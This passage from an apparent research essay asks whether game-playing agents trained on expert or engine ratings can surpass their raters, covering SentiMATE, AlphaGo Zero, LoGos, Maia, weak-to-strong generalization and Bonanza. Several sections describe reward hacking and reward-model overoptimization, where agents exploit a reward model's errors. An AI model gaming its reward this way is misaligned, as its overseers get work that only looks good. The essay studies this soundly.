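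Approval therefore added something that imitation alone had not. The two superhuman results are harder to interpret, because Ibarz and colleagues also experimented with simulated raters, whose preferences came from the game's score. Such a rater has no human level of play for the agent to exceed. The researchers also found reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high predicted reward by exploiting the reward model's mistakes instead of playing well.

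### Chess moves judged by the tone of comments

In *SentiMATE*, Kamlish, Bentata Chocron and McCarthy (2019) trained a chess program on people's written comments about moves. They started with about 300,000 commented moves, most of them from an online forum. One network picked out the comments that judged a move's quality, and another decided whether each judgement was favourable. This left about 15,000 moves labelled good or bad. A third network learned to predict the label from the board before and after the move, and the program, SentiMATE, played the move with the best prediction. It learned from people's approval of other people's moves, and nobody rated the moves it played itself.

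SentiMATE won 81 of 100 games against an opponent that moved at random. Because SentiMATE had trouble delivering checkmate, the researchers stopped each game after 40 moves and gave the win to the side that Stockfish judged to be better. SentiMATE also won both its games, one with each colour, against a version of DeepChess that could look only one move ahead. DeepChess had learned from the results of professional games. Neither program made random choices, so further games would have repeated these two.

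An 81% score against random moves is very weak. A beginner who simply took every unprotected piece would probably do better. But the result is little evidence about expert raters, because the comments came from players of widely varying strength and lost much of their meaning when they were turned into labels. The network that labelled them was right about 91% of the time in testing, yet it classified "Feckless move" and "An atrocious display" as mildly positive. The labels also didn't distinguish a slight inaccuracy from the loss of a queen.

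The choice of training moves was probably a handicap too. People comment on moves that people play, and even weak players seldom put their queen where a pawn can take it for nothing. The network would have seen few such blunders, but it had to reject several of them on almost every turn. Tesauro had given unrated backgammon moves random scores to deal with the same problem. SentiMATE also had far less data than DeepChess, which trained on more than a million positions. A network trained the same way on as many comments by a grandmaster might have played almost as badly.

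Alrdahi and Batista-Navarro (2023), in *Learning to Play Chess from Textbooks (LEAP)*, used a much stronger judge. They took 1,164 sentences about 91 games from *Chess Strategy*, a textbook by the international master Edward Lasker, and labelled each by whether it discussed a move and whether it favoured that move. Their best language model scored 68% on a measure that balances missed labels against false ones. Textbook prose is hard to label because a sentence can recommend a move without naming it, or discuss a move to explain why it would have failed.

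This work tested how well a model could read an expert's judgements, and no program used those judgements to play chess. Alrdahi and Batista-Navarro also misreport SentiMATE's result. They give the 81% as if it covered both opponents, but all 100 games were against random play.

### Two Go networks, one taught by people

In Go, the clearest comparison between learning from humans and learning from wins involved imitating human moves rather than training on human approval. For the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues trained one network on games that human amateurs played on an internet server, and another of the same design by self-play. They then tested both networks, and a larger self-taught one, on games between professionals.

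| | Taught by human games | Self-taught, 3 days | Self-taught, larger network, 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the professional's move | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

The self-taught player was nevertheless the stronger of the two, so the weaker one agreed with experts more often, as in Tesauro's 1992 experiment.

More surprisingly, the second row shows that the self-taught networks predicted the winners of professional games better, although they had never seen a human game. On this measure, always giving both players a 50% chance would produce an error of 0.25, and perfect predictions would produce zero. One sentence in the author manuscript reverses this result, but the figures are clear. Some of the gap may come from the training method. When the researchers trained the network on human games, they gave the results only a hundredth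 of the usual weight to keep it from memorising them.

Professionals are not necessarily wrong when they disagree with AlphaGo Zero's network. Without search, the network was not far beyond the best humans, with an Elo rating about 90 points below that of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui. AlphaGo Zero needed search to reach superhuman strength, and search often picks a different move from the network's first choice. Gavin argues in *A ceiling for human expertise* that professionals must choose a suboptimal move at least half the time, because AlphaGo Zero plays far better than any person and differs from professionals on half their moves. But that figure describes the network without search, so it doesn't show how often professionals differ from the superhuman player.

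A perfect player would sometimes disagree with professionals even when neither was wrong. Suppose two moves are equally good in 40% of positions, and each player picks between them at random. The players will then disagree in 20% of all positions. The network trained on human games to predict what people would play still missed the professional's move 46% of the time. To count human errors, we would have to measure how much each move reduced the chance of winning, as well as how often the engine chose a different one. A further problem, which Gavin concedes, is that the argument treats a game as a set of independent moves.

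The AlphaGo Zero paper also shows that a program can start by imitating human moves and still become much stronger than human players. AlphaGo Master learned from human games first, then trained by essentially the same self-play method as AlphaGo Zero. It beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games. AlphaGo Zero later beat Master 89–11, but we can't tell how much learning from human games weakened Master, because Master also differed from Zero in using hand-made inputs and rollouts.

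### When the rater is a superhuman engine

If human raters misjudge some good moves, a stronger rater should misjudge fewer. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used KataGo to rate the moves of LoGos. LoGos is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and it reasons in words before naming a Go move. It first learned to imitate KataGo's written-out analysis of positions drawn from a set of more than 10 million, along with worked examples from mathematics and programming. It then proposed its own moves and was rewarded according to where KataGo ranked them.

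KataGo's first choice earned up to 1, its second or third up to 0.8, and its fourth to tenth up to 0.6. Any other move earned 0.1 if LoGos gave its answer in the right format. LoGos also had to estimate its win rate after the move, and it lost a little reward for a poor estimate. For moves ranked second to tenth, the full formula is

reward = c − 0.1 · 10d / (1 + 10d) − 0.2 · 10g / (1 + 10g)

where *c* is 0.8 or 0.6, *d* is the error in the estimated win rate, and *g* is how far the move's win rate falls below the best move's. Suppose LoGos plays the second-ranked move, which is 2 percentage points worse than the best, and its estimate is off by 5 points. With *d* = 0.05 and *g* = 0.02, the reward is 0.8 − 0.033 − 0.033, or about 0.73. Rewarding only the first choice, or the top three equally, gave weaker results than this graded scale.

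After the first stage of training, LoGos chose one of KataGo's candidate moves in 60 to 70% of 1,000 test positions, about as often as a network that imitates beginners. The second stage raised this to 88.6%, compared with 87.8% for a KataGo network trained to imitate top amateurs and professionals. Ma and colleagues conclude that LoGos plays at a professional level.

That conclusion rests partly on how often LoGos agrees with its own rater, and a gap of 0.8 points on 1,000 positions could be due to chance. Ma and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between this measure and Elo ratings from games among several models, so it can distinguish strong players from weak ones, but it may not distinguish two players of similar strength.

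Ratings alone were not enough to train a strong player. Ordinary language models that skipped the first stage and were only rewarded for their Go moves all scored below the beginner network's 67.4%. If a model seldom proposes a good move, any rater will find little to approve of. LoGos therefore owes its strength to imitation as well as approval, and KataGo was the expert for both.

KataGo learned mainly from winning, so a reward based on its ratings indirectly reflects game results and is free of many human prejudices. KataGo rates move 37 as sound, so the move would almost certainly be among the ten candidates, and LoGos would earn a good reward for playing it. A panel of professionals in 2015 might have taught LoGos to avoid it.

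A superhuman rater still passes its errors on to the program trained on its ratings. If the best move in a position is outside KataGo's top ten, LoGos scores 0.1 for playing it, the same as for a blunder. This is most likely to matter where KataGo is known to be unreliable, as with groups of stones that loop back on themselves. The argument that training on approval makes an agent miss undervalued moves therefore also applies when the rater is an engine, but the agent will miss different moves than it would with human raters, and probably fewer.

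LoGos did not become superhuman either, even though its rater, KataGo, was. In one game against another Go program, it held a large advantage for 160 moves, then lost it within the next 40. LoGos received each position as a list of moves, and it tracked the board less accurately as the list grew. Ma and colleagues largely solved this by adding a grid that showed where the stones were. KataGo's judgement did not cause the weakness. Similarly, Tesauro's judgement had little to do with the blunders of his 1987 network.

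The researchers also asked strong amateurs to check 226 of LoGos's answers. The amateurs accepted the move in 218 of them. Of those, they judged the explanation correct in 121, rejected it in 37, and found it too vague to judge in 60. KataGo had rated only the moves and the estimated win rates, so LoGos could earn full reward for a good move with a bad explanation.

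## Can many raters together teach better play than any one of them?

Tesauro was the only rater of his 1987 backgammon network, and KataGo was the only rater of LoGos. The makers of a Go program could instead hire a hundred professionals. Pooling their ratings would cancel out the mistakes that differ from one professional to the next, but not the mistakes they share. The panel would make those shared mistakes more reliably than any one member.

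### What averaging removes

We can write one rater's rating of a move as

r = q + b + e

where *q* is the move's true chance of winning, *b* is the *shared bias*, an error that most raters make in the same direction, and *e* is *noise*, an error that varies from rater to rater or from day to day. Averaging over *n* independent raters leaves *q* and *b* as they were and divides the typical size of the noise by √n. With 100 raters, noise of 6 percentage points shrinks to 0.6.

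Suppose each rater's noise is typically 6 points per move, and the raters undervalue shoulder hits by 8 points but have no bias about the other two moves:

| Move | True chance of winning | Average rating | One rater puts it above the solid move | A panel of 100 puts it above the solid move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid move | 50% | 50% | – | – |
| Tactical move | 53% | 53% | 64% of the time | Almost always |
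| Shoulder hit | 54% | 46% | 32% of the time | Almost never |

The panel is much better than one rater at recognising the tactical move, but worse at recognising the shoulder hit, which is the best move of the three. A single rater's noise sometimes outweighs his bias, and averaging removes those lucky errors too.

A reward model pools comparisons in much the same way. If raters prefer the shoulder hit to the solid move in 32% of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula scores the shoulder hit about 0.75 lower, and an agent that maximises the score always plays the solid move.

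As Cunningham notes, the error of an average answer is smaller than the average person's error. But the panel may do worse than its best member. If one professional in the hundred had avoided the shared bias, his rating would barely have moved the average.

Voting has the same weakness. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority choosing between two options does better than its members if they err independently and each is right more than half the time. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024), a study of chess teams, cites an experiment in which groups failed at problems that some of their members had solved. The other members could not easily check the correct solution, so they voted it down. A quiet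 move in Go is also hard to check.

### Which kind of error was the verdict on move 37?

Experts probably doubted move 37 mostly because of a bias they shared, since nearly every rater would have learned the same rule against shoulder hits that high. Pooling many players' games did not remove this bias from AlphaGo's imitation network, which gave the move a very low probability. However, that network had learned to predict the moves people play, rather than the moves they approve of.

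First reactions to the move also differed, and a player with Takemiya's taste for the centre might have approved of it at once. A large enough panel would have averaged out such differences, but it would probably still have preferred a more ordinary move.

The spread of many professionals' separate ratings would show how much noise there is, but not how much bias, because the professionals could all make the same mistake.

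### Programs that outplay the people they imitate

The best experiments on pooling used chess programs that imitate people's moves. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use that word for cases where a program trained to imitate a group gets better results than the group's best member. They prove that plain imitation cannot do this if every member contributes equally. A perfect imitator plays each move with the group's average probability, so its expected result is the average of the members' results:

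R(imitator) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, and Shoresh and Loewenstein saw the same effect when they paired two chess programs and picked at random between their moves whenever they disagreed. Against Stockfish, the programs scored 40% and 35% of the points on their own, and the pair scored between the two. When the researchers used a third network, trained on the results of the pair's games, to choose which program to follow, the score rose to 54%.

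A program that imitates people can beat them if it always plays the group's most common move. A setting called *temperature* controls how often it does so. At 1, the program plays each move as often as it predicts people would. Near 0, it nearly always plays the most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote.

Suppose three players each find the best move half the time, and each makes a different blunder the other half. A program that copies their moves in the same proportions also plays the best move half the time. At a temperature near 0 it plays the best move every time, because that move has a probability of 50% and each blunder only about 17%. But if all three players choose the same blunder 60% of the time, the program at that temperature always blunders, and does worse than any of them.

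Zhang and colleagues trained networks on games from Lichess, a free chess site, and limited each network to players below a certain rating. The networks saw the games only as text, without a board or the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks limited to players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. The network limited to players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players.

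For the network limited to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The network's chance of winning rose by an average of about 2 percentage points per move. Relatively few positions accounted for most of the gain, as we would expect if the network was mainly avoiding individual players' blunders.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third network's failure to a lack of diversity. In common positions, the players it was trained on chose a narrower range of moves than the weaker groups did. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a noisy 1500 player, but that a 1500 player is not like a noisy 2000 player. If so, stronger players have more of their errors in common. But all three networks ended up near 1500, so the limit may also have come from the networks, which were fairly small and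 had to infer each position from a list of moves.

Maia, a family of chess programs built to play like people, shows a similar pattern. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes a separate network for each rating band from 1100 to 1900, trained to predict the next human move and used without search. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* compares playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual errors tend to average out. Maia 1100 had a Lichess blitz rating of 1487 according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), and *ChessArena* (2025) puts it at about 1600, so it plays roughly 400 to 500 points above the people it copies.

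Lichess's claim that every Maia plays above its band is doubtful for the strongest one. *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance* found that the ratings of Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 were within 200 points of each other. Together with the other two figures, that would put Maia 1900 at 1800 at most, below the players it imitates. This is a rough estimate because the ratings come from different dates, but it agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that pooling helps most when the players are weak.

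Pooling also preserves habits that most players share. Shoresh and Loewenstein compared Maia 1900 with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned from self-play, in 10,000 positions where the two chose different moves. Maia captured, gave check and castled more often, and Leela moved more often on the flanks. Chess writers had already described these preferences in people, along with a reluctance to move backwards, which Maia did not have. The comparison doesn't show whose move was better in each position.

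All these programs learned from moves that people played, and nobody rated the programs' own moves. The arithmetic still applies to approval reward, because an agent that always plays the top-rated move follows the pooled opinion of its raters. The benefit would probably be smaller, though, because raters with time to think already reject many of the blunders that people play. Professionals' ratings should contain even less noise for a panel to remove.

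### When the majority is wrong

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues describe two other ways a model can outperform its sources. They simulated experts who wrote about invented facts, sometimes incorrectly, and trained language models on the text. When 100 experts each knew a random fifth of the facts, the model answered over 80% of the questions correctly. Most experts were wrong about any given fact, but their wrong answers varied, so the right answer was still the most common.

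Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so the most common answer may be wrong. A model can still learn the right answer if people write mostly about what they know. A Go panel could copy this by having players like Takemiya judge fights for the centre and leave other positions to other players. If everyone's vote counted equally on every move, the majority would overrule him.

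The remaining way is to combine facts that no single expert knows all of, which worked less well. The model answered 34% of the questions that required this correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. When it could write out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly.

None of these methods would clearly help with a good move that every rater marks down. Abreu and colleagues say their scheme does not cover "skill discovery". Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts could not.

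### Crowds against world champions

Large public games have tested pooled judgement. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played a four-month game against more than 50,000 people, who had a day to vote on each move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

The crowd, known as the World, played far better than its average member could have, but voting was only part of the reason. Four young experts recommended moves, and the voters usually followed one of them, Irina Krush, who worked with other strong players. Many participants also used engines. On the other hand, the World discussed its plans on public message boards, where Kasparov could read them.

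In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, played a game on Chess.com against a team of about 143,000 people, called the World, who voted on their moves. The pieces' starting squares were shuffled, so memorised openings were little use. The rules banned engines, although the organisers could hardly check whether every voter complied. The World forced a draw after 32 moves. Carlsen said afterwards that it had played very soundly but had perhaps not chosen the most enterprising options. Voting tends to produce that style because a bold move needs support from many people who would not have played it themselves.

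Another crowd of nearly 70,000 people lost to the former champion Viswanathan Anand on the same site in 2024. Even the draw with Carlsen doesn't show that a crowd can outplay its best member, because strong players could argue for their preferred moves before each vote, and one grandmaster with a day per move might also have drawn.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

A single weak judge can also train a stronger player, provided that the player has learned something elsewhere. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with language models and chess puzzles. They trained a small model on the correct first moves of 50,000 puzzles, had it answer another 50,000, and trained a larger model on those answers, including the wrong ones. They measured how much of the possible improvement the larger model achieved:

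gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − teacher)

For example, if the teacher solves 20% of the test puzzles, the student 36%, and a student trained on correct answers 60%, the first student has recovered 16 of 40 points, or 40% of the gap.

Students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but could recover more than 40% when the teacher was only a little smaller than the student. For any given teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share. Results improved when the researchers used models of intermediate size, each teaching the next. The students therefore usually beat their teachers, contrary to the ceiling claim, but did much worse than they could have if trained on correct answers.

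The student models already had some ability to solve the puzzles, because their earlier training included games by players rated 1800 or higher. Bad answers from very weak teachers damaged this ability in some students, which ended up worse at the puzzles than the same model without any puzzle training.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, found that such an ability may still be recoverable. They studied Maia-2, a single network that can imitate players of different ratings, in positions where it blundered when imitating weak players but found the best move when imitating strong ones. When it imitated players rated below 1200, it chose the best move 14.4% of the time. Retraining only its output layer raised this to 82.8%. The rest of the network already contained most of the information required to choose the best move, but the researchers had to train the output layer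 on the best moves to make use of it.

Burns and colleagues also compared noise with bias, using science questions instead of chess. They trained students on two sets of answers that were equally accurate overall. When the errors were random, the students became much more accurate than the answers they had learned from. When the errors came from a simpler model that was easy to copy, the students improved little on that model.

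Later work achieved much larger gains on chess puzzles. In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), the teacher solved 6.9% of the puzzles, but larger students trained on its answers solved between 22.1% and 38.1%. Training on correct answers would have brought the largest student to about 40%, so the teacher's answers produced roughly 95% of that gain. Some of the gain probably came from learning how to give an answer, since every model scored zero before training.

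Uzunoğlu and colleagues then trained a filter to predict, from the teacher's internal activity, which of its answers were right. About 95% of the answers that the filter kept were correct, and they came mostly from easier puzzles. The researchers trained a chain of increasingly large students, each on the filtered answers of the one before, and the final model reached 48.2%. The same model reached only 40.0% when trained instead on an equal number of correct answers to randomly chosen puzzles.

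The filter had to learn from puzzles with known solutions. Go openings have no known solutions, so a filter for professionals' ratings of moves like move 37 would have to learn from game results or a strong engine's analysis.

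## What happens when the agent searches or trains hard against expert judgement?

A program can get more out of its raters' judgement by looking further ahead before applying it, or by training longer to score well on it. Looking ahead made chess programs stronger than the best human players while people still wrote the programs' evaluation functions. But training too long against a fixed reward model makes a program worse, and it can end up playing moves that the raters themselves would reject.

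### A piece count that finds sacrifices

Chess beginners learn that a pawn is worth 1 point, a bishop 3 and a queen 9. Suppose a program playing White evaluates a position only by adding up the values of its own pieces and subtracting the values of Black's. In a level position, White can give up a bishop. Black takes it, White gives check, the king moves, and White takes the queen. If the program stops counting when Black takes the bishop, the sacrifice scores −3 and the program rejects it. If it looks three moves further, the sacrifice scores +6 and the program plays it.

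The score is +6 only if Black has nothing better. Chess programs usually assume that each side will choose the move that scores best for itself, a rule called *minimax*. If Black can ignore the bishop and keep the count level, the sacrifice scores 0.

Search delays the judgement until the consequences of the sacrifice are on the board. The raters therefore only need to see that White is better off with an extra queen, which even a beginner can do, and don't have to approve of the sacrifice itself.

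Now suppose that White gives up the bishop only for lasting pressure. Black's king is stuck in the centre, and Black's pieces must defend it for the next thirty moves. If White wins nothing back within the search, every line ends at −3 and the program rejects the sacrifice, however many lines it examines. If the programmers had given White 1 point for the exposed king, the sacrifice would score −2. The program would prefer it to keeping the bishop only if they valued the pressure at more than 3 points. For sacrifices of this kind, the program depends on human judgement as much as it did without search.

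### Programs that searched with human judgement

Deep Blue's designers wanted to build in every evaluation term from chess books, plus others for known weaknesses of computers, according to their slides for Hot Chips, a processor conference. The machine's 480 chess chips examined 200 million positions a second on average. Tesauro's method of learning from preferred moves helped adjust some of the weights in Deep Blue's mostly hand-made evaluation.

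*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) credits Deep Blue's win over Kasparov to massive, deep search, and describes the dismay of researchers who had tried to build human understanding of chess into their programs. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) also lists a complex evaluation function among the reasons for the program's success. Either way, the knowledge in that function came from humans, and Kasparov presumably understood more about chess than was built into the chips.

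Stockfish also used hand-written rules until 2020. *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search* (Hoki and Kaneko, 2014) says that chess already had evaluation functions that could outplay grandmasters. Stockfish is weaker evidence than Deep Blue, though, because game results had filtered the human ideas in it. Its developers tested and tuned their rules in many thousands of games between versions of the program.

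The shogi program Bonanza shows more clearly what search adds to expert judgement. Shogi is Japanese chess, in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. Hoki and Kaneko fitted Bonanza's evaluation, which had more than 40 million adjustable weights, to about 48,000 recorded games, most of them between professionals. For each position, the training compared the player's move with every other legal move, and tried to make the total of this quantity small:

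1 / (1 + exp(a · (s(chosen) − s(other))))

Here *s* is the score that a shallow search gives each move, and *a* sets how sharply the curve bends. The quantity shrinks as the chosen move's score rises above the other's. The Bradley–Terry formula uses the same curve, so the player's choice is treated as if he had compared his move with each alternative and preferred it every time. Bonanza learned by imitation, but its evaluation resembles a reward model because it reflects what experts prefer.

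With a shallow search, the finished evaluation picked the expert's move in only 37% of test positions. Deeper search still made the program much stronger. Hoki and Kaneko played it against copies of itself that searched one move less deeply. It won 94% of games when it looked two moves ahead and its copy looked one, and 78% when it looked eight ahead and its copy looked seven. The seven steps from one move to eight add up to about 2,100 Elo points. Both sides used the same evaluation throughout, so the gains came from search, though they may be smaller against other opponents.

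Even so, Bonanza, the reigning computer champion, lost in March 2007 to Akira Watanabe, a professional who had won the Ryuo title three times (The Japan Times' *Computer no match for the king of shogi* (2007)). In April 2013 a team of programs beat five professionals by three games to one, with one draw. The Japan Times' *Pro shogi players defeated by computer programs* (2013) reports that GPS Shogi won the last game against Hiroyuki Miura, a top-ranked player since 2001. GPS Shogi had adopted a variant of Bonanza's training in 2009. Five games are a small sample, and in 2014 Hoki and Kaneko still wrote that no shogi evaluation could outplay the game's grandmasters.

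They also tested how much the quality of the human players mattered by refitting the evaluation to games between amateurs on an internet server. The version fitted to the weakest group, rated 1010 to 1279, won 33% of its games against the version fitted to expert games. The one fitted to the strongest amateurs, rated 2050 or more, won 42%. A 33% score means a deficit of about 120 Elo points, far less than the gap between a weak amateur and a professional. The test makes the amateur games look more useful than they were, because the refitting started from weights partly learned from the expert games. The result is still hard to reconcile with the ceiling claim, because the two programs differed much less in strength than the players they had learned from.

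### What learning from wins added

In August 2020 Stockfish gained a small neural network that could replace its hand-written rules for evaluating positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the version with the network scored 63% against the version with the old evaluation over 60,000 fast games, a gain of 93 Elo points, and gained 89 points in slower games with more processors.

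The network behind this first gain learned to predict the scores that a moderately deep search gave to millions of positions, rather than learning from a reward for winning. At that stage, the search presumably relied on the hand-written rules. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from training the network to estimate quickly what a search based on human judgement had found, and then searching again with those estimates.

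Stockfish later began learning from the play of a program trained to win. Stockfish 14, released in July 2021, learned from billions of positions supplied by the Leela Chess Zero project, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. When the developers deleted Stockfish's hand-written rules in 2023, those rules were about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, so they would score about 19% against it. Lichess' *SF wiki exploration NNUE training outer flow* quotes the 250-point figure from Stockfish's own wiki. By then the program used the hand-written rules only in positions that were nearly decided, and removing them lowered its rating by around 2 points (Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation*).

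Better network designs and more data also contributed to the 250 points, so how much came from learning from wins is unknown. AlphaZero scored 64% against an earlier Stockfish, a lead of 100 points. These are large margins between engines, but they were gains over programs that already outplayed grandmasters.

### When the agent finds the reward model's mistakes

Karpathy's second objection to an approval-trained AlphaGo was that it would find positions the reward model overrated. This happens even if the model's errors are random. If the errors are independent of the positions' true quality and vary by the same amount, the agent's highest-scoring position out of thousands will tend to be fairly good and also have a large error in its favour, and on average only half of its apparent advantage will be real.

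That alone would make progress slower than it looks, but true quality would still rise with the score. Quality would fall only if the errors got worse in the positions the agent steers towards. A reward model trained on ordinary professional games might learn that a wall facing the centre is usually a good sign. An agent trained against it for long enough could build walls everywhere and neglect the corners. The raters would see at once that such positions were bad, but the model's training data included none of their judgements of anything similar.

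Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human raters, because human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed. The large model labelled about 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and could check each result against the large model's score.

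They measured how far the agent had moved from its starting behaviour by a quantity called the *KL divergence*, which is zero at first and grows as the agent makes choices it would once have made rarely. If *d* is its square root, the true score followed

R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

when the agent generated many answers and kept the one with the highest predicted score, and

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

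when reinforcement learning trained it. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the first formula gives 0.8 at a distance of 1, a peak of 1.25 at 2.5, and 0 at 5. All the way down, the smaller model's predicted score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after picking the best of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

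"True" here means only what the raters would have said. In Go, an agent at the peak would play the way its raters like best, and would still avoid good moves they dislike. Past the peak, it would begin to lose their approval too.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly did better than chance. A larger agent did not reach its peak sooner than a smaller one, though the researchers tried only two sizes. Training the agent directly on preferences, without a reward model, doesn't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the second formula to methods of this kind.

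A common safeguard subtracts a penalty from the reward when the agent departs from its starting behaviour. The penalty for each choice is proportional to log(p/p₀), where p₀ is the probability that the original agent gave the choice and p is its probability now. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did no more than stopping training early would have done. In Go, it would also discourage moves that people rarely play, even if the raters liked them. If the agent began by imitating people, the penalty for always playing a particular move would be 1.2 units for a move that people play 30% of the time, and 9.2 for one that they play 1 time in 10,000, like move 37.

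### How far fresh ratings and better models help

The obvious remedy is to show the raters what the agent now does and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi did this for four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), again with a large model in place of people. In the first round, the true score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even when the divergence was high. Retraining worked best when they used all the ratings, old and new.

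The gains flattened after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Agents that restarted each round from their original behaviour did best, while those that continued from an over-optimised state often failed to recover. A Go agent that restarted every time would have to relearn what it had discovered, so restarting may not suit a long training run like AlphaZero's. Wolf and colleagues used small models, and their larger reward model did better, so four rounds need not be a general limit.

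Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much a larger set of ratings helps when nobody adds fresh ones. In their mathematical model, the improvement over the starting behaviour obeys

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread in the quality of answers, *K* is the KL divergence allowed, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of answers relevant to a given question. Once *K* passes the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit and may do harm. The safe amount of optimisation therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of ratings.

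Their experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak true score closely followed the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth proportional to M or its square root fitted badly. If the same relationship held for Go, raising Karpathy's 100,000 comparisons to 30 million would increase the peak by only about a fifth.

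The problem would probably be less severe in Go than in the mathematical model. In the model, ratings provide no information about an answer that nobody compared, whereas a professional's verdict on one Go position provides some information about thousands of similar ones. Aouad and colleagues also chose all their comparisons in advance, so their law does not cover raters who keep correcting the agent's latest mistakes.

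### Which effect would be stronger in Go?

Picking the answer that a reward model scores highest out of 60,000 is also a kind of search, but it can lower true quality, whereas Bonanza was still improving when it searched eight moves ahead. One likely reason is that a game search follows actual moves and captures, and the opponent's best reply often shows that a position is worse than it looked. A chatbot's answer gets no such test before the reward model scores it. Bonanza's evaluation had also learned from many positions that experts avoid, because its training covered 368 million pairs of chosen and rejected moves.

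This protection is weaker in Go than in chess or shogi. Much of a Go position's value lies in loose territory and influence, which a search of ten moves seldom settles. Hoki and Kaneko did not expect their method to work in Go, where programs of the time did better with searches that played games out to the end. More search can also hurt a program whose evaluation was trained on game results. KataGo's success on endgame puzzles rose and then fell as it searched more.

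If the raters judged positions and kept judging the agent's newest play, the benefit of search would probably outweigh the damage from over-optimisation. Even a quarter of the Elo points that search added to AlphaGo Zero's network would amount to more than two amateur dan ranks. The gain would be even safer if the search reached finished games and scored them by the rules. In Karpathy's design, the reward model is built once from 100,000 comparisons and the agent then trains against it for a long time, so the damage from over-optimisation would probably outweigh the benefit.

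The designers could limit the damage by stopping near the peak. They could find it by showing raters games by earlier and later versions of the agent and asking which version played better. They could also let the versions play each other and keep the winner, but they would be selecting the agent partly by its results.

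## Would later or better-informed ratings have saved move 37?

An expert may change his mind about a move after watching it work or trying to punish it. Suppose the makers of an approval-trained AlphaGo had asked a 9 dan professional to score move 37 immediately, twenty moves later, after the game, or after spending an hour testing replies against the program. The three later scores would probably have been higher than the immediate one, but much of the extra information behind them would have come from game results or from a program that had learned from results.

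### Four scores for one move

A professional who scored the move immediately could have relied only on his training, including the rule against shoulder hits on the fifth line. He would probably have rated it below several ordinary moves, and the agent would have learned to avoid it.

Twenty moves later, the professional would have seen Lee's answer and known that nothing had gone badly wrong for Black. Twenty moves are often enough to show whether a tactical sacrifice worked, because by then the player who made it has usually either won the stones back or failed to. But move 37 gained influence over the centre, and by Hassabis's account the stone mattered about a hundred moves later. Even halfway through the game, the commentators could not tell who was ahead. At move 57, the professional would still have had to guess what the influence was worth and separate the effect of move 37 from that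 of the twenty moves since, so he would probably have given it a middling score.

After the game, he would have known that Black had won, and he might well have joined in the admiration most commentators expressed that evening.

He could have played White himself at the spare board, pushing along the fourth line or trying to cut, and watched how the program replied. If every attempt failed, he would have had good reason to doubt the rule. He still might not have scored the move above the alternatives. KataGo rates several moves in this position about equally, so an accurate rater would give them nearly equal scores. Better ratings could have stopped the agent from learning to avoid move 37, but the agent would still have played it only some of the time.

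Paul Christiano, who later led the Atari preference experiments, proposed in 2014 that agents should aim for a well-considered rating instead of a quick one. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, that estimates how highly a human, Hugh, would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Arthur only predicts what Hugh would conclude, so Hugh doesn't have to spend a week on every Go move. How far this would help with move 37 depends on how Hugh would use the week. If he only thought about the move, he would correct his slips but probably keep the rule he learned as a child. He might drop it after a week of playing the position out against strong opponents.

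### What a rating after the result contains

If a rater gives 1 to every move in a game the program won and 0 to every move in a game it lost, his scores record only the result. A reward model trained on them would learn to estimate the program's chance of winning, which AlphaGo's value network learned from the results of 30 million games, without a rater. At a minute per game, one person working nonstop would need 57 years to score that many.

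A real rater would mix the result with the opinion he already had. If *z* is the result (1 or 0), *r* his earlier estimate of the move's chance of winning, and *w* the weight he gives the result, his score is

w · z + (1 − w) · r

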